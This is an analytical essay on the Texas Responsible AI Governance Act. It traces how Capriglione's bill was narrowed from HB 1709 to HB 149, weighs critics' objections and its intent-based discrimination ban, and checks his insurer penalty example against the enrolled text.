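### Political speech and constitutional rights

In February 2025, while defending HB 1709, Capriglione wrote to Pluribus News that Texans had valid reasons to demand accountability, "from algorithmic biases to censorship concerns". HB 1709 did little about censorship beyond having its advisory council investigate it. HB 149 as filed went much further, prohibiting AI systems that intentionally discriminated against people for their political views and barring online services from using AI to remove, demonetise or otherwise restrict users because of their political speech.

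Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, called the change in this version "surprising and disappointing". In Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, he said that the Supreme Court had "more or less" rejected such provisions. NetChoice made the same objection, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about 2021 laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Babwah Brennen's description was about right, since the court sent the dispute back to the lower courts in 2024, but the majority reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds are protected expression.

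Capriglione did not immediately respond to Pluribus News, and he does not appear to have answered Babwah Brennen publicly. But he had good reason to know of the objection, because NetChoice submitted its testimony to the House committee he chaired. Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, also addressed testimony on the bill to him there.

The committee first tried to repair the provision by exempting speech that violated a developer's or deployer's published terms of service. A platform could therefore have escaped the ban by writing suitable terms. Capriglione's floor amendment then replaced the entire provision with a ban on developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of infringing, restricting or impairing a person's constitutional rights. The Senate later added that the new provision does not create or expand any right.

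The replacement clause largely meets the free-speech objection, but it does little about the censorship that concerned Capriglione. The Constitution mostly restrains government, so a private platform that removes someone's posts does not normally violate the First Amendment. The clause is more useful against government, but it requires a sole intent to infringe rights, so a police force that used AI to track protesters could say it also wanted to manage traffic. Capriglione's original concern is now left mainly to the new advisory council, which is to evaluate whether technology companies use AI to censor competitors or users but has no binding powers.

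In a separate undated statement, FIRE criticised TRAIGA by name, arguing that such proposals "run headlong into the expressive rights" of people who build and use AI models. It opposed broad liability for what a model might produce and said that existing laws gave victims of discrimination a remedy. These complaints fit HB 1709 better than HB 149, which dropped most of the duties that would have created such liability. Capriglione does not seem to have replied to FIRE either. The Act's general assurance about free speech would be a weak answer, since nearly the same assurance in HB 1709 did not satisfy critics.

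### Jobs

At the Texas Tribune Festival in November 2025, Capriglione asked who in the audience thought AI would take their job within five years, and about six people raised their hands. LEAP, a programme at Sam Houston State University, paraphrased his reply as saying the rest were in denial. Daniel Culbertson, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, disagreed and expected AI to assist workers more than replace them.

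The joke suggests that Capriglione expected considerable job losses, but the Act does nothing about them. They would be hard to address through a list of forbidden uses, because an employer who replaces clerks with software is usually doing something lawful that the state wants to encourage. In the slides, Capriglione gave job creation as a reason to make Texas the global centre of AI. He also proposed updating the state's workforce training and creating new credentials and degree programmes, which would have been a more direct response to "economic disruption" than anything in the Act. The only training the Act requires is for state agencies and local governments, on how to use AI.

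## Why the bill was narrowed

Capriglione made the deepest cuts in March 2025, when he replaced HB 1709 with HB 149. Criticism from industry and free-market groups probably explains most of that rewrite. But he had dropped several proposals before he filed HB 1709, and a House committee removed another protection in April.

### The cuts, version by version

The table compares the May 2024 slides, the Act and the text of HB 1709. The HB 1709 text comes from *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills.

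| Feature | May 2024 framework | HB 1709 | The Act | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Risk management programme | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | HB 149 as filed, March 2025 |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None | HB 149 as filed |
| Consumer notice | All AI systems | High-risk systems that interact with consumers | Government agencies and health care providers | HB 149 as filed |
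| Appeal | Explanation or human appeal | Appeal and explanation | None | House committee, April 2025 |
| Small-business exemption | Yes | Yes | No | HB 149 as filed |
| Discrimination | A risk for companies to address | Duty covers unintended discrimination | Ban on intentional discrimination | HB 149 as filed |
| "Systemic risk" models | Yearly safety report | None | None | Autumn 2024 draft |

The most ambitious proposal, a yearly safety report for the most capable models, was dropped first. Capriglione's slides proposed that developers report themselves if their model could do a wide range of non-physical tasks better than half of skilled adults. His autumn draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, did not include this category of model.

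Capriglione does not appear to have said why the bill was narrowed. The test would have been hard to apply, since the slides didn't specify which tasks counted or who would do the measuring. Politics may also have played a part. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) contrasted HB 1709 with a California bill on catastrophic risks that the state's governor had vetoed in September 2024, shortly before the Texas draft came out.

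Between the autumn draft and HB 1709, Capriglione reduced the bill's duties but raised its fines. He required impact assessments once a year instead of twice. He removed a requirement that deployers assign competent people to oversee AI decisions, although he had signed an open letter from state lawmakers, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, which called the human element "crucial". The draft would have let people sue over prohibited uses, though only for court orders and legal costs. HB 1709, like the earlier slides, allowed no private lawsuits. The fine for an ordinary uncured violation rose tenfold, to between $50,000 and $100,000.

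Two changes to definitions probably mattered more. The draft counted a system as high-risk if it was a "contributing factor" in a consequential decision. Under HB 1709, it had to weigh more heavily than any other factor. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, told Meyer that a company could escape the law by assigning someone to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. He said this had happened with New York City's law on AI in hiring.

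HB 1709 also narrowed the definition of "consumer." The draft had covered every Texas resident, but the bill excluded anyone acting in an employment context. It still listed employment among the consequential decisions about consumers. It is therefore unclear whether a job applicant would have had any protection, although Meyer expected recruitment to be one of the uses the bill affected most.

Capriglione filed HB 149 on the last day for new bills, and it looks like a longer text that someone cut down in a hurry. The Texas Legislature's copy skips section numbers, defines "personal data" twice and still defines "sensitive personal attribute" even though the ban that used the term had been removed. The bill also dropped the small-business exemption, probably because small firms no longer had many duties to be exempt from. Even the Act retains a remnant of HB 1709. It presumes that a defendant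 "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care.

The right to appeal lasted a few weeks longer. HB 149 as filed widened it from decisions by high-risk systems to decisions by any AI system that harmed a person's health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights. The House committee's text of 10 April, Capriglione and Bhojani's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025), omitted the appeal and exempted insurers from the discrimination clause. A later version treated federally insured banks as compliant with that clause if they followed banking law.

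### Colorado's law or the European Union's

News reports disagree about where HB 1709 came from. Pluribus News reported that it borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 AI law, while The Texas Tribune named the EU's AI Act as the model. Reason, a libertarian magazine, added the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights. The magazine also attributed audits and risk categories to the original text of HB 149, which had neither, so it probably confused the two bills.

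Both main accounts are partly right. HB 1709's central duties follow Colorado's law, which the lawmakers' open letter summarised as requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to disclose key information to consumers. The bill's list of banned uses follows the EU Act, as do some details, such as the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision, which is worded much as it is in the Act. Meyer gives the most accurate account, which is that HB 1709 resembled Colorado's law and both arguably drew on the EU's approach.

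The bill's origin mattered politically because a blue-state or European model was embarrassing for Republican legislation. Free-market groups called HB 1709 a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", according to Pluribus News, and Adam Thierer described its approach as "European-style".

### Criticism of HB 1709

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that discrimination law already applied to AI, so HB 1709 would add "a third layer of regulation". This is a fair objection to the prohibition itself, but Omaar overlooks the purpose of the assessments. A tenant who doesn't know that software scored the application is unlikely to sue, and an assessment might find discrimination before it harms anyone.

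*Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government by the lawyer Oliver Roberts, argued that the definitions of "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" were circular. The bill defined a consequential decision without mentioning substantial factors, so the definitions weren't circular, but Roberts was right that the test was vague. If a landlord reads an applicant's software score and then meets the applicant, it is hard to say whether the score or the meeting influenced the decision more. Roberts recommended laws against specific harms, whether or not someone uses AI to cause them. The Act targets specific harms, but it applies only to AI.

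HB 1709 required a new impact assessment only after a deliberate change that increased the risk of discrimination. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, predicted that companies would be rewriting their assessments constantly, because developers modify frontier language models almost every month. Most routine updates would not have triggered a new assessment, but companies would have had to work out which ones did.

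Capriglione could have answered much of this criticism by simplifying the assessments and clarifying the definitions. He also removed the duty of care, which suggests that the dispute was about more than drafting.

### Explanations of the rewrite

In February 2025, Capriglione was still defending HB 1709 as a way to hold companies accountable for bias and censorship, while promising to keep working with stakeholders. A month later, he had abandoned it. Spencer Ward, by then executive director of the technology caucus, explained at the time to Pluribus News that HB 149 was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the past few months.

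Ward didn't name the stakeholders. Capriglione said the 2024 respondents had agreed that any rules should cover only high-risk uses. HB 149 dropped that category altogether, but the respondents may have meant it as an upper limit on regulation rather than a request for it.

By June Capriglione was explaining the change himself. Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation; awaits governor's okay* quoted him as calling the Act "a pivot toward harmonizing AI policy within existing privacy and consumer protection frameworks". He told the IAPP that he hadn't wanted to be "overburdensome" and had been "listening to industry". He also said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, whereas Texas aims to prevent and respond to harms from misuse. This is a fair description of the two laws, but it does less to explain why he changed his approach, since he had spent 2024 preparing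 a law like Colorado's.

Observers put more weight on outside pressure. MultiState attributed the rewrite to industry complaints that the requirements were vague and too broad. In *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), the Transparency Coalition blamed a technology lobby emboldened by President Trump's return to office and said Capriglione's Republican colleagues "felt the weather change" in February. Pluribus News also thought the administration's hands-off approach had given the critics more influence.

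This account fits the dates and The Texas Tribune's report that HB 1709 never reached a House committee, which suggests that Capriglione doubted it could pass. But none of these sources names a legislator who withdrew support.

Robert Brown, the lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that one goal may have been to "placate federal lawmakers enough to avoid a complete moratorium". The timing counts against this. Capriglione said he had done most of the work before Congress proposed the moratorium, and the House had passed HB 149 by late April. The Senate later amended the bill but left the main private-sector provisions largely unchanged. Brown also thought that no version of the bill could survive the moratorium as drafted, so a milder bill would have gained Texas little.

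In a looser and more plausible version of Brown's theory, Capriglione may simply have wanted to avoid a quarrel with his own party in Washington. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP BuyIn Against 10Year Moratorium* (2025) placed his bill at the centre of a debate driven by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

The rewrite satisfied only some of the critics. Thierer at first praised HB 149 as "a sensible course correction", but Texas Policy Research recommended a vote against it, according to the group's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. Scott Babwah Brennen, on the other side of the debate, called the new bill "far more minimalist".

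### Outcomes and intent

Capriglione described the autumn draft as "risk-based" and the final bill as "outcomes-based". The second label is misleading because, under the Act's discrimination clause, a bad result is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove a violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a law firm's analysis, points out that a company could violate the clause without ever discriminating against anyone.

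A landlord who buys screening software to exclude disabled applicants violates the Act even if the software doesn't work. But a landlord who buys it in good faith hasn't violated the Act, even if the software wrongly excludes hundreds of disabled applicants.

The label makes more sense as a contrast with HB 1709, which required reports and assessments. The Act instead names certain harms and lets companies decide how to avoid them. David Dunmoyer seems to have had this contrast in mind when he told The Texas Tribune that the bill focused on outcomes by setting clear boundaries. Capriglione later used the word "misuse", which describes the Act better.

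The intent requirement also fits poorly with the bill's stated aims. The statement of intent in the Texas Legislature's bill analysis describes AI systems that may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make erroneous decisions, but a ban on intentional discrimination does not address inadvertent bias.

There is still a good case for requiring intent. A company knows its own purposes but can't always predict how a model will treat every group, especially once customers adapt it. If a statistical gap were enough for liability, a cautious company might give up software that was fairer than the people it replaced. Other laws also still apply to unintended discrimination, including federal employment law, which has long recognised disparate impact. Biometric Update went too far in saying that the Act reaffirms the existing standards for human decisions, because those standards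 don't always require intent.

The main argument against the intent requirement is that intent would be "very hard to prove", according to the Transparency Coalition's guide. Few companies record an intent to discriminate, and a model trained on past decisions can reproduce a bias that nobody intended. The attorney general may demand high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, data and outputs, along with performance metrics and other necessary documents. This material would often show a disparity, but it would much less often show that anyone intended it.

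Companies also have less reason to look for bias. HB 1709 would have made it a violation to ignore a foreseeable risk of discrimination, but a company can now avoid testing its software for bias without breaking any rule. The Act does protect a company that discovers a violation through testing, but a company that set out to discriminate would usually know that without a test. The defence is therefore mainly useful to a large firm that learns what one of its teams has done.

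Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin liked the bill's focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios" but objected that citizens can't sue. The intent requirement strengthens his objection, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways a victim can obtain a company's internal messages. Under the Act, only the attorney general can seek such evidence. The right to sue in the autumn draft would not have fully satisfied Welch, because it offered no damages and did not cover the duty of care.

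The intent requirement suits some of the prohibitions better than others. The purpose of an app that makes sexual deepfakes is usually obvious from the product, but discrimination by software is often accidental. Capriglione could have required intent for sexual deepfakes and kept a modest duty of care for discrimination.

### The insurer and the 5,000 homeowners

In Capriglione's example, an insurer wrongly denies cover to 5,000 homeowners. If each denial cost $80,000 to $200,000, the insurer's total liability would be between $400 million and $1 billion.

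The Texas Legislature's enrolled text does not support that figure. The higher range applies only to violations that a court considers uncurable, and most wrongful denials seem curable because the insurer can reopen the applications and offer cover. A denial would be harder to cure if the homeowner's house had burned down in the meantime. The range for curable violations is $10,000 to $12,000, which lowers the total to between $50 million and $60 million. The IAPP article applied the higher range to any violation left unfixed after 60 days, and its quotations from the statute match earlier versions of the bill more closely than the Act.

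If the insurer met the conditions for a cure within 60 days, it would pay nothing. Even without a cure, a court could treat the use of one tool as one violation rather than 5,000, because the Act bans developing or deploying a system with a forbidden intent. The penalty would then be at most $200,000, plus any daily penalties.

But the insurer would probably not have violated the Act, because its mistakes were honest and the discrimination clause exempts regulated insurers. The exemption also covers the developers of their AI systems, and the Act gives no agency except the Department of Insurance authority over the business of insurance. The homeowners would have to rely on insurance law.

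HB 1709 would have done more for the homeowners, though less than the example suggests. Insurance was on its list of consequential decisions, so a large insurer would have had to assess the tool every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. That duty did not cover ordinary errors. If the mistakes were random, the homeowners' main protection would have been an explanation and an appeal, and they could have appealed only if the denial harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

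If the tool had discriminated against a protected group, the insurer would have had to notify the authorities and the affected homeowners. It could have been fined $50,000 to $100,000 for each breach of its duties that it failed to fix within a 30-day cure period. If each denial counted as a separate breach, the fines would total $250 million to $500 million, which is much closer to the exposure Capriglione described.

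The example fits the May 2024 slides best. In them, Capriglione listed "performance and accuracy" first among the risks of high-risk systems and proposed giving people affected by insurance decisions an explanation or a human appeal. HB 149 as filed might also have helped, because losing home insurance plausibly affects a person's welfare and the bill did not yet exempt insurers. The committee Capriglione chaired removed the appeal and added the exemption more than two months before the interview.
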